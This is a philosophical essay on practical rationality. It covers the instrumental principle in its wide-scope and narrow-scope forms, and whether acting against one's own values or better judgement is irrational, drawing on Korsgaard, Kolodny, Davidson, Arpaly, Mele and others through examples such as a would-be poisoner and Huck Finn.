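Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in 1895, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but refuses to accept its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true then the conclusion is true, but the Tortoise still refuses. Giving another desire to someone who is unmoved by the means to their ends would fail in the same way as giving another premise to someone who will not draw inferences.

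Skidmore (2002), in *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, classes Dreier's argument as transcendental, meaning that it tries to show that a sceptic's position undermines itself. A person who asks what she would gain by taking the means to her ends is already asking what end doing so would serve. Skidmore thinks that such arguments can justify some principles of practical reason but cannot give morality a rational foundation. If so, a Humean can defend the instrumental principle with an argument that does not also support a principle condemning the desire for mud.

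However, a mere disposition could also stop Dreier's regress. If the art lover tended to do what he believed would achieve his ends, he would buy the painting without needing a further desire. This tendency is a fact about his psychology. He needs it to act on his desires, but that does not yet show that he would be at fault when it failed.

### Wide and narrow scope

The instrumental principle can take two forms, which differ in how much the word "requires" governs:

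- **Narrow scope:** If you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you intend M.

Suppose a man intends to poison his uncle and believes that he must buy poison to do so. On the narrow form, it follows that rationality requires him to intend to buy poison. The wide form rules out only having that intention and belief while not intending to buy poison. He can satisfy it by intending to buy poison, by giving up his intention to poison his uncle, or by giving up his belief that he must buy poison to do so.

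| What the poisoner does | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the plan and the belief, and does not intend to buy poison | Violates it | Violates it |
| Forms the intention to buy poison | Complies | Complies |
| Gives up the plan | It no longer requires him to intend to buy poison | Complies |
| Stops believing that he must buy poison | It no longer requires him to intend to buy poison | Complies |

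He is therefore irrational in the same cases under both forms, but they differ on whether, while he has the plan, anything requires him to intend to buy the poison.

Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes two intuitions that make this difference important. A murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison someone just by making the killing his goal. But if he fails to take the means to it, he is irrational in the same way as someone who bungles a worthy project. One could accommodate the first intuition by restricting the principle to ends that people ought to have. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, objects that we then could not explain what is rational about pursuing a bad end cleverly. The wide form fits both intuitions, since it implies that the murderer who bungles his plan is irrational but not that he ought to buy poison.

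The wide form also gives the Humean an answer to Korsgaard, who challenged him to explain why it is irrational for someone to neglect an end that he was free not to have. On the wide form, the end does not have to give him any reason to take the means. The fault lies in intending the end without intending the means he believes necessary, just as Ana's fault over the holiday cottages lay in the combination of her three preferences. If the man who counts blades of grass intends to count those in the park tomorrow, believes that he must catch the early bus, and does not intend to catch it, he is irrational whatever one thinks of counting grass. The wording of step 5 leaves room for this charge, because the charge does not depend on the value of his end.

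This protection lasts only as long as the intention does. If Ana intended to ring her brother, she could satisfy the wide form by dropping the intention when her programme became exciting, and she could do the same every Sunday. Finlay quotes Korsgaard's reply that someone who always let herself be diverted in this way would never really will an end. He answers that this is at most an objection to always doing it, just as the advice to brush one's teeth allows for an occasional lapse. People may also abandon ends permanently. If Finlay had resolved as a child never to make his own children eat vegetables, he would not be irrational to insist later that his daughter eat hers.

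Among the further objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* is that the wide form treats all the ways of restoring coherence alike, though they do not seem equally rational. If the poisoner has good evidence that he must buy the poison, he would hardly become more rational by ceasing to believe it. Defenders can reply that separate standards for belief rule out dropping the belief.

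Ends that a person cannot give up are more troublesome. If the poisoner could change neither his plan nor his belief, he could become coherent only by intending to buy poison. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the only available means to doing what they ought to do, then he ought to intend to buy poison after all. Michael Bratman responds that people have reason to be coherent only because they have reason to govern themselves. Someone who cannot revise an end is not governing himself in that part of his life, so he loses his reason to be coherent there. Bratman accepts that the poisoner would still be irrational if he did not intend to buy the poison.

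### Whether there is a reason to be coherent

Bratman's answer depends on a distinction between what rationality requires of people and what they have reason to do. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny argues that there is no reason to be coherent as such. For example, it is better for the poisoner's uncle, and probably for the poisoner too, if he goes on planning the murder but never buys the poison. Coherence usually helps people achieve their ends, but that hardly gives them a reason to be coherent when it would not help, or when the end is murder.

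If Kolodny is right, the narrow form is less alarming than it looks. It would still imply that rationality requires the poisoner to intend to buy poison, but not that he has any reason to. However, as Wallace and Kiesewetter observe, it then becomes unclear why people should care about being coherent, or why they treat "irrational" as a serious criticism. The art lover, for example, could admit to being irrational and ask what is wrong with that.

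Raz and Kolodny have also argued, more radically, that it is a myth that rationality requires people to match their means to their ends, since incoherence is only a by-product of failing to respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem for such views. Suppose a shopper has good enough reasons to go to the supermarket, but would be equally justified in staying at home. He intends to go and knows that he must take his bike, but does not intend to take it. His reasons allow each of these attitudes on its own, but the combination seems irrational. Benjamin Kiesewetter replies that someone who keeps an intention he will not carry out is liable to waste time and effort, which gives him a reason to drop it. This reply is convincing if the shopper has turned down an invitation in order to go, but less so if keeping the intention does him no harm.

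A Humean could adopt a version of the radical view by saying that desires provide reasons to take the means to their objects. Anyone who neglected the means would then neglect a reason. But the poisoner would also have some reason to buy poison, even if his other desires gave him much stronger reasons not to. Humeans who find this unacceptable have a motive to treat coherence as a separate requirement, but they must then answer Kolodny's question.

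### Whether anyone can break the principle

A principle can guide people only if they can break it. Economists sometimes infer people's preferences entirely from their choices, and almost any choice then counts as an attempt to get what one most prefers. Korsgaard thinks Hume has the same problem. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* (Sinhababu 2011) quotes her example of Howard, who is in his thirties and will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He refuses because he has a horror of injections. He has not miscalculated, and he agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding the needle.

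According to Korsgaard, Hume identifies a person's end with what he wants most, and judges what he wants most by what he does. On this view, since Howard avoids the injections, avoiding them must have been his end, and he took an effective means to it. She concludes that Hume is "committed to the view that people cannot violate" the instrumental principle.

Sinhababu replies that Humeans can measure a desire by its standing strength, which is fairly stable, or by the force with which it moves someone at a given moment, which rises when its object is vivid to him, as happened with Roberta and the film. A sleeping smoker can want to quit more than he wants to smoke, even though he would light up if he woke in a smoky room. This would also explain why he avoids smoky rooms. Sinhababu thinks that momentary force determines what people do, but standing strength determines what is rational for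 them to do. Howard pictures the needle vividly and his sixties only faintly, so he can act irrationally by the standard of his own desires.

This is a good answer to the charge that Humeans must infer people's ends from their conduct, but it does not cover every version of Howard. If he dreads injections so much that even his standing desire to avoid them is stronger than his desire to live past fifty, Sinhababu has to call his refusal rational. Korsgaard would still call him irrational, because he acknowledges that the long life is the greater good.

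Finlay argues that nobody can break the instrumental principle, even when it is about intentions. He thinks that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, which is the same as intending to do whatever is necessary for it. Suppose he wants to spot a kitten on a dark floor so that he doesn't step on it. He believes he must turn on the light, and he knows the light will startle the fish. He does not intend to startle the fish, because he would make no adjustments to ensure that it happened. But he would make adjustments to ensure that the light came on, as long as he believed he needed it to see the kitten. Finlay concludes that anyone who intends an end already intends what he believes necessary for it. On his view, the principle seems undeniable only because it is a truth of logic, and truths of logic cannot prescribe action.

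Finlay therefore has to explain away the apparent violations. A smoker who has resolved to quit has another cigarette, but he can still quit tomorrow, so he has not passed up a necessary means. If he had resolved never to smoke again from that moment, Finlay thinks the smoker could not light up without abandoning the resolution. Korsgaard's example is a woman determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters who walks away in terror when her turn comes. Finlay says that by then she is no longer resolved to ride.

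Raz objects that a person's guilt and inner conflict can show that he still has the end he is neglecting. Finlay answers that people also feel guilty about neglecting things they merely wish for or think they ought to do. Finlay is probably right that many apparent violations are changes of mind, but his examples do not show that all of them must be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a weaker view, on which someone intends an end only if she has some disposition to revise her attitudes when she is fully aware that they clash. A disposition can fail to show, as when a fragile glass survives a fall. So a person could sometimes intend an end, know the means and not intend to take them, though she could not do this with all her ends all the time. This view explains the smoker and the woman at the roller coaster about as well as Finlay's does, and it makes it possible for people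 to break the principle.

Finlay thinks that everyday talk of irrationality has meaning. When a footballer loses his temper and commits a foul that loses his team the match, people call him irrational because he acted on a passing rage and against his lasting desire to win. They could say the same of Ana if she acted on a passing wish to see the end of an episode and against her lasting desire to be close to her brother. On Finlay's account, they would be judging her by her own more stable desires, and she would not have disobeyed any command of reason.

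## Whether it is irrational to act against one's own values

Finlay would judge Ana by her more stable desires, but a desire can last for decades without being one of a person's values. An ex-smoker may crave cigarettes for the rest of his life and never think the craving worth satisfying. Step 5 of the argument is about an agent who fails to act on her values, so we need to know what makes something a value before we can decide whether she is irrational.

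### Valuing and desiring

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson points out that what a person "most wants" can mean either the desire strong enough to move her or the thing she values most. Sometimes people see nothing good in what they want. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without thinking the injury would be even a small good that other considerations outweigh. More often, people value what they want, but their desire is out of proportion to how much they value it. Ana may think that a good programme is worth an hour of her time and that her brother is worth much more, and still feel more strongly drawn to the programme.

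On Watson's account, a person's values are the ends and principles she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good and defensible life. He admits that few people have a complete plan for such a life, but thinks most have some long-term aims they are willing to defend.

Guilt is not enough to make something a value. Watson imagines a man who is reluctant to move away from his family, and feels bad about the idea, purely because of his upbringing. If the man judges that moving would be right, Watson does not count his reluctance as one of his values. Ana's attachment to her brother could have been like this. If her childhood training had left her with only a twinge of guilt on Sundays, she would go against her upbringing when she watched television, but not against her values. In fact, she would defend the attachment in a calm moment, so Watson would count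 it as a value even if her parents' praise started it.

Harry Frankfurt had proposed a different account a few years earlier, on which a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to be the one she acts on. Watson objects that this wish is only one more desire. If Ana wants to watch television, and also wants not to be the sort of person who watches television on Sundays, she might not care which desire she acts on. Watson thinks that people normally ask what is most worth doing, and that their wishes about their own desires follow from the answer.

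Piper replies in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that calling an end "defensible" does not make it so. Someone whose favourite activity is howling at the moon could, in a cool moment, present it as part of a good life. This is a fair objection if Watson's account is meant to show that people's values are justified. It matters less here, because step 5 requires only a way to tell which of a person's ends are their values, and howling at the moon could well be one of this person's values.

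### Values and whims

Humeans can draw a similar distinction that relies less on judgement. Hubin, in *Desires, Whims and Values* (2003), suggests that values tend to last, to survive reflection, and to explain many of a person's other desires. Ana's attachment to her brother explains why she worries when he is ill and why she was pleased when he moved closer. Her wish to see how an episode ends explains little else about her. Hubin calls this only a rough description, far from an analysis.

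A Humean who draws this distinction might say that only values give people reasons to act. Hubin thinks this goes too far. Walking home in the rain from a formal event, he might feel like taking off his shoes and stamping through the puddles. He does not value stamping through puddles, but if it wouldn't interfere with anything he cares about, the whim seems to give him a reason to do it. He therefore proposes that any desire can give a reason unless it conflicts with the person's values. On this view, the squash player's desire gives him no reason, however strong it is, because it conflicts with his values.

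Whether Ana had any reason to go on watching then depends on what counts as a conflict between a desire and a value, which Hubin leaves open. More plausibly, a desire conflicts with a value only when its object goes against the value, as with a wish to humiliate her brother. If a desire also conflicted with a value whenever it used up time that could have served the value, Ana would have had no reason to watch, but she would also have had no reason for most of her other pleasures, since she could have spent almost any evening on her brother. On the narrower reading, she had a reason to watch and, presumably, a better reason to ring. She acted on the weaker reason, but whether this was irrational is a further question.

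### Acting against a value without acting against a judgement

Watson says that a person's values, together with her beliefs about the facts, produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. But a person can fail to act on her values without acting against her judgement, because people do not always draw the conclusions their values support. Ana cares about her work and her health as well as her brother, and she may never have asked what all this implied for that evening. Or she may have asked, and sensibly concluded that she was exhausted and could ring on Monday. She would not have acted against her judgement in either case.

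Values and judgements can also conflict. Hubin allows that people can be wrong about what they value. Suppose Peter sincerely says that nothing matters to him as much as his career, but for years he has turned down promotions so that he can live near his sister. He now judges that it would be best to take a job abroad, but turns it down. If his sister is as central to his life as this suggests, Hubin can say that Peter has acted on one of his values and against his judgement. For Watson, the verdict depends on what Peter would defend in a calm moment. If he really would defend his career, he has acted against both his values and his judgement.

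A value like closeness does not usually require anything on a particular day. Watson adds that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value, this would be evidence that she did not hold it. So if Ana went a year without feeling the slightest wish to ring her brother on a Sunday, we could reasonably doubt that she valued closeness with him, but we would not be accusing her of irrationality. To show that not ringing on one Sunday was irrational, a critic needs to find some other attitude that it conflicted with, usually a judgement that she ought to ring or that ringing would be best.

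### Two rules about judgement and action

In *The Enkratic Requirement*, Coates explains why enkratic rationality requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do, not just to do it. Sara is tipsy and believes she should stick to non-alcoholic drinks, but she decides to have another beer and accidentally picks up a non-alcoholic one. She has done what she believed she should, but she has been irrational in the same way as if she had picked up the beer she wanted. Someone who intends to do what she should but fails because she is clumsy has not been irrational.

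The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi quotes a fuller version from John Broome, which adds two conditions. Applied to Ana, it requires her to intend to ring if she believes that she ought to ring, that intending to ring would cause her to do it, and that she would not ring without that intention. The added conditions exclude cases in which Ana thinks her intention would make no difference, for instance because the telephone lines are down.

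In 1970, the American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a related rule, the principle of continence, which requires people to perform the action they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. He called an action incontinent if the agent does it intentionally, believes that she could do something else, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. *Weakness of Will* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a weaker rule would be enough to condemn incontinent actions. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* quotes a later version by Davidson that only forbids intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available action would be better.

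Davidson's later, weaker rule may miss one kind of failure. In *Akrasia and Irrationality*, Tenenbaum describes a depressed man who knows that he can and should go to work to support his family, but stays in bed and does nothing else that he considers worthwhile. This condition is traditionally called accidie. If the man is not intentionally doing anything, he breaks Davidson's original rule but not the later one. He also breaks the enkratic requirement if he does not intend to go to work.

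The two rules give these results for different versions of Ana's Sunday:

| Ana's attitudes on Sunday | Enkratic requirement | Davidson's later rule |
|---|---|---|
| She values closeness but makes no judgement about ringing, and watches television | Not broken | Not broken |
| She believes that she ought to ring and that ringing would be better, and intends only to watch | Broken | Broken |
| She judges that ringing would be better but does not believe that she ought to, and watches | Not broken | Broken |
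| She believes that she ought to ring and tries to, but her phone has died | Not broken | Not broken |

Davidson thought that a person could act against her judgement only in a limited sense. On his view, Ana can watch television while judging that ringing looks better in the light of everything she has considered, but not while judging, without qualification, that it is better. The encyclopedia compares her to a detective who sees that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard did it. Michael Bratman's example of Sam suggests that people can also act against an unqualified judgement. Sam, who is depressed and has drunk most of a bottle of wine, says plainly that it would be best to stop, but carries on drinking. If people like Sam exist, Davidson's account of how incontinence happens is incomplete, but his principle still applies to them.

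Most modern Humeans could accept both rules, because neither requires anyone to make a particular judgment. Hume himself could not accept both, because he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good, and Davidson's principle forbids almost exactly that.

### Irrational by her own lights

Davidson says that a person who acts against her better judgment has a reason for what she does but no reason for doing it rather than the alternative. According to Tappolet's summary in *Weakness of Will*, Michael Smith holds that a person who is not motivated to do what she judges best is practically irrational.

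On Smith's view, to believe that one has most reason to do something is to believe that one's fully rational self would want one to do it. The fully rational self acts as an adviser to the actual person, whose needs may differ from its own. A fully rational Ana might need no reminder to ring her brother, but she could still want the actual, forgetful Ana to set one. Suppose Ana believes her fully rational self would want her to ring, but she has no desire to ring. Her desires then differ from those she thinks it would be rational for her to have, so Smith concludes that she is irrational by her own standards. She resembles someone who believes the evidence shows that her brother is at home, yet does not believe that he is at home.

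This argument depends on Smith's view of what a belief about reasons is, but not on where Ana's values came from or whether her belief about her fully rational self is true. Many people think they ought to ring their relatives but have never considered what a fully rational version of themselves would want. Smith can reply that their belief is still about what that version would want, even if they would not put it that way. A realist about reasons will say instead that the belief is about the reasons themselves, and that a fully rational self's wishes at most reflect those reasons.

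The argument also applies only to someone who is unmoved. Ana does want to ring, so it needs another step to cover her. If she believes that her fully rational self would want her to ring more than to watch, but her desire to watch is stronger, the relative strength of her desires doesn't match her belief. Mele (2005), in *Weakness of the Will*, explains that this can happen because a close or vivid reward can strengthen a desire without making the person think any better of the reward. Ana's desire to watch may be stronger because the programme is on the screen in front of her, while her brother is on the other side of town.

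### When the judgement is the mistake

Robert Audi, Alison McIntyre and Nomy Arpaly reject the assumption made so far, that when people act against their judgement about what is best, the action must be at fault. Such a judgement can be careless or unjustified like any other, and the action that goes against it may be more reasonable.

The best-known example used to defend acting against one's own judgement comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim to escape from slavery. He believes that he ought to turn Jim in, because he thinks of Jim as Miss Watson's property, but when he has the chance he cannot do it. In a 1990 paper, McIntyre argued that Huck's judgement took account of Miss Watson's supposed rights but left out his friendship with Jim and much else that mattered. Someone who acts against her judgement may therefore be doing what she has most reason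 to do. As Tappolet puts McIntyre's point, a person can be sensitive to reasons that she is unable to recognise.

Arpaly's own example, from a 2000 paper, is Emily, who has always thought it best to do a doctorate in chemistry. As the years pass, she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. Her talents do not suit the subject, and the students who are doing well are very unlike her. Whenever she reconsiders, she dismisses her feelings and concludes that she should continue. One day she quits on impulse, still believing that she should have stayed. Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally, although her action makes no sense to her. Arpaly writes that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief," and Emily's quitting conflicts with that one belief but fits a great many of her other beliefs and desires.

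Tenenbaum doubts that Huck is acting against his judgement. If Huck does the right thing for the right reasons, it is unclear why we should trust what he tells himself over what he does. Tenenbaum thinks we can be surest that someone has acted against her judgement when that judgement was stable and well founded. He imagines a divorce lawyer who knows very well why she should not gossip about a famous client, has often resisted the temptation, gives in at a party and regrets it at once. Saying that she briefly changed her mind would attribute to her a stranger kind of irrationality than acting against her judgement. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lessons that Arpaly and Jonathan Bennett draw from it.

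These doubts are less of a problem for Emily's case. She has reconsidered several times and reached the same conclusion each time, so her judgement is stable even though it is badly founded. Joshi avoids the problem with Huck by stipulating what Huck thinks, without claiming to describe Twain's character accurately.

*acting rationally* (2019), a blog post about Arpaly's paper, quotes her as saying that she does not advise people to act against their own judgement. Such advice would be hard to follow, because if Emily accepted that her judgement was wrong, she would no longer hold it, and quitting would not go against it. Arpaly is describing when people act rationally, and someone can act rationally without being able to tell that she is.

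### Incoherent, or less rational overall

Defenders of the traditional view can agree that Emily is better off out of chemistry and still fault her thinking, because she acted against her own conclusion about what her reasons supported. According to the encyclopedia, the traditional view gives a person's judgement a special procedural authority, even when it is wrong.

Whether the two sides disagree depends on what they are assessing. Emily has three options: she could stay in the programme believing that she should, quit while still believing that she should stay, or change her mind and quit. If she stays, her action fits her judgement, but both conflict with most of what she knows and feels. If she quits without changing her mind, her action fits most of her attitudes but conflicts with her judgement. Only changing her mind and quitting avoids both kinds of conflict. Arpaly's example gives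 good grounds for preferring the second option to the first, but not for thinking that the second is faultless.

Arpaly sometimes accepts that acting against one's judgement is irrational even when following it would be more so. In a passage from *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she describes people who would be "significantly irrational" if they followed their judgement and "only trivially so" if they went against it. The example supports the claim that acting against one's judgement can be less irrational overall than following it, but not the claim that the combination of judgement and action is coherent.

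Coates reaches a similar result by distinguishing local from global requirements. A local requirement concerns only some of a person's attitudes, whereas a global one concerns all of them. Someone who believes that she should go on a foolish diet, and intends to, can satisfy the enkratic requirement locally without being rational all things considered. Emily violates that requirement. Coates thinks that an intention like hers can still be fully rational, because it responds to good reasons, but that her whole state of mind is not, because her belief about what she should do is irrational. Joshi agrees that people who act against their judgement are always irrational, but says that the fault of someone like Huck is theoretical, in that it lies in his belief rather than his action.

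It is less clear how to judge which course is more rational overall. Counting the attitudes that fit each course gives some strange results. Suppose a landlord was brought up to despise a certain minority. After careful thought, he concludes that he ought to let a flat to a family from that minority, but his contempt colours nearly everything else he feels, and he turns them away. Refusing probably fits more of his attitudes than letting the flat would have, yet hardly anyone would call it the more rational choice. Arpaly could answer that the contempt has no good basis, but then she would be judging his choice by the quality of his reasons rather than by how many of his attitudes fit together.

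The example of Huck Finn does not decide between Humeans and realists, since both can explain why he has reason to let Jim go. A Humean can say that Huck cares more about Jim than about Miss Watson's property, so letting Jim go better serves what Huck wants. A realist will say that Jim's freedom is a reason to let him go regardless of what Huck cares about.

### McIntyre's second thoughts

In 2006, McIntyre returned to the subject using Richard Holton's account of weakness of will. Holton thinks weakness of will consists in abandoning a resolution, which is an intention that a person forms in order to resist a temptation she expects to feel. Suppose Ana resolves on Saturday to ring her brother however exciting the programme is, and on Sunday she gives in to the excitement. McIntyre says that such a lapse always involves a procedural defect, because the person has used a technique for managing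 herself and it has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* observe that McIntyre was implicitly criticising her own earlier view, which equated what is rational with what one has most reason to do.

McIntyre does not return to the traditional view, however. She thinks practical rationality has several aims, and that failing at one of them is not always bad enough to be called "irrational". Holton gives the example of a silly resolution to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. Someone who gives in and drinks has failed to manage himself, but holding out whatever the consequences would be far less rational.

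McIntyre also points out that, on the traditional view, people can avoid irrationality by making excuses. On Sunday evening, Ana might admit that ringing her brother would be better and go on watching. Or she might persuade herself that he is probably busy, so watching is best. The excuse makes her judgement match her action, so she breaks neither the enkratic requirement nor Davidson's principle. McIntyre thinks it is usually more rational to stay clear-headed. This seems right, since Ana fails to ring either way, and the excuse adds a belief she holds because it is convenient.

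Coates shows that a match between judgement and intention can also come about by luck. Ryan believes that he should exercise but is too lazy to intend to. Then his boss drops a hint, and he starts exercising to please her, although he disapproves of his own servility. He now intends to do what he believes he should, but he is no more responsive to his reasons than before. Coates concludes that to satisfy the enkratic requirement, the belief and the intention must match and also rest on the same considerations.

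### Whether it matters how she came by the value

Mele says that when someone acts against their own judgement, philosophers usually assume that they acquired the judgement rationally. In his view, the action is irrational, at least to some degree, because it conflicts with a rationally acquired belief. This gives a defender of step 5 a new argument. If no reasoning produced Ana's attachment to her brother, perhaps her judgement that she should ring is not rationally acquired either, and she can ignore it without being irrational.

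This argument fails on Mele's definition of the relevant belief, which is a belief about what is best from the point of view of the agent's own values, desires and beliefs. To acquire it rationally, Ana has to work out correctly what her values support that evening, and she can do this however she came to have those values. Similarly, a traveller can plan a sensible route to a town even if she can't remember why she wants to visit it.

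Four cases help to separate the origin of a value from the person's present attitude to it. Suppose that Jane's love of music came from her class and counts as rationally acquired, and that Ana's attachment to her brother came only from her parents' praise. Jane has a concert ticket but stays at home, and Ana does not ring her brother. In one version of each story, the woman still endorses her value and has rationally judged it best to act on it, but intends only to watch television. In the other version, she no longer endorses it. Jane has decided that music had become her way of avoiding people, and Ana has learned that her brother was stealing from their mother. Both still feel the old desire, but judge it best not to act on it.

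| Is it irrational not to act? | Enkratic requirement | Mele | Arpaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane, who still endorses her value | Yes | Yes, to some degree | Yes, but perhaps only trivially if her judgement is a mistake |
| Ana, who still endorses her value | Yes | Yes, to some degree | Yes, but perhaps only trivially if her judgement is a mistake |
| Jane, who no longer endorses it | No | No | Possibly, if her change of mind is a mistake |
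| Ana, who no longer endorses it | No | No | Possibly, if her change of mind is a mistake |

Jane and Ana get the same result in every column, so the result depends on whether they still endorse the value, not on how they acquired it. On Watson's account, this is because an end that a person disowns is no longer one of her values, so she does not act against her values if she fails to act on it. If Ana rang her brother after disowning her attachment, she would be acting against her judgement.

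Smith would give the same verdict on the two women who still endorse their values, provided that their desires differ from what they believe they would want if they were fully rational. A realist could add a criticism that the enkratic requirement leaves out. If Jane's experience gave her strong evidence that music was worth loving, she might be failing to respond to her reasons when she disowned it. This criticism would apply however she had come to love music. Hume would not consider the action irrational in any of the four cases.

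The origin of the judgement matters more than the origin of the value. Suppose Ana believes she ought to ring only because she read it in her horoscope, and she does not intend to ring. Mele's explanation does not cover this case, because she did not acquire her belief rationally. Coates and Joshi would still say that something is wrong with her state of mind, but they would blame her belief. So we can tell from how a judgement arose which of two clashing attitudes to correct, even though they still clash.

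### Irrational or only incapable

Ana's cousin Marco does not judge that he ought to ring his brother, and he has no value that could lead him, through reasoning, to do so. His attitudes do not conflict, so nobody can criticise him on the basis of the enkratic requirement. If he is missing a reason to ring, he cannot come to see it by reasoning, but that does not make him incoherent.

A harder case is someone who does make the judgement and whom no further reasoning could have moved. Watson later argued that this is true of everyone who acts against her judgement. As Mele reports the argument, Ana cannot have chosen not to resist the television, or thought that resisting was not worth the effort, because either would mean she had changed her mind about what was best. If she misjudged how much effort it would take, she was mistaken rather than weak. The only explanation left is that she was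 unable to resist.

Mele answers with a story about a boy who has agreed to become his friend's blood brother. The boy judges it best to cut his palm straight away and moves the knife towards his hand, but stops when he sees the blade close to his skin. He still thinks it would be best to go through with it and is annoyed with himself for losing his nerve. Later he tries again without looking, and succeeds. The story seems coherent, and if it is, a person can choose not to carry out a decision without changing her mind about what is best. Mele adds that people can usually do something about a tempting desire, such as looking away from what tempts them, promising themselves a reward for resisting, or picturing a slice of chocolate pie as a wedge of chewing tobacco. Ana could have switched the television off between episodes.

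Some people may be unable to do what they judge best. Mele mentions compulsive hand-washers who believe they should not be washing their hands. According to the encyclopedia, Nick Heather regards addiction as a special kind of akrasia, but Edmund Henden does not. Henden points out that many addicts try very hard to stop, with effort that would normally be enough to succeed at a task, and that we do not criticise their rationality the way we criticise someone who gives in to a second dessert.

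A person can be irrational even when he is unable to be otherwise. Coates imagines a man whose highly qualified doctor tells him that he has only a few months to live. The man knows that he should believe the doctor but cannot bring himself to do it. Even if he is unable to change his mind, his attitudes conflict and he violates a rational constraint on belief. The same could be true of a hand-washer who intends to wash her hands while believing that she ought not to. Her inability removes the ground for reproaching her, but she may still be irrational. Henden's observation may be about reproach, in which case it is compatible with the addict's attitudes being incoherent.

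An agent who fails to act as she intends may be unable to do so rather than irrational. If Ana intends to ring but her phone is dead, or illness leaves her unable to speak, her reasoning is not at fault. Nor can an agent be incoherent unless it has attitudes of kinds that can conflict. An animal that acts only on appetite, as Watson supposes most animals do, makes no judgements about what is best, so it cannot act against one.

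Watson thinks a compulsive desire would defeat anyone with normal self-control, while a weak person gives in because he has not developed the self-control that most people have. On his view, the weak person is to blame for that earlier failure. The encyclopedia cites evidence that people manage temptation better by planning ahead and getting outside help than by resisting it when it comes. Even if Ana could not have talked herself off the sofa on Sunday evening, she may have been able to reason on Saturday that she would not ring once the programme had started, and to ask her brother to ring her.
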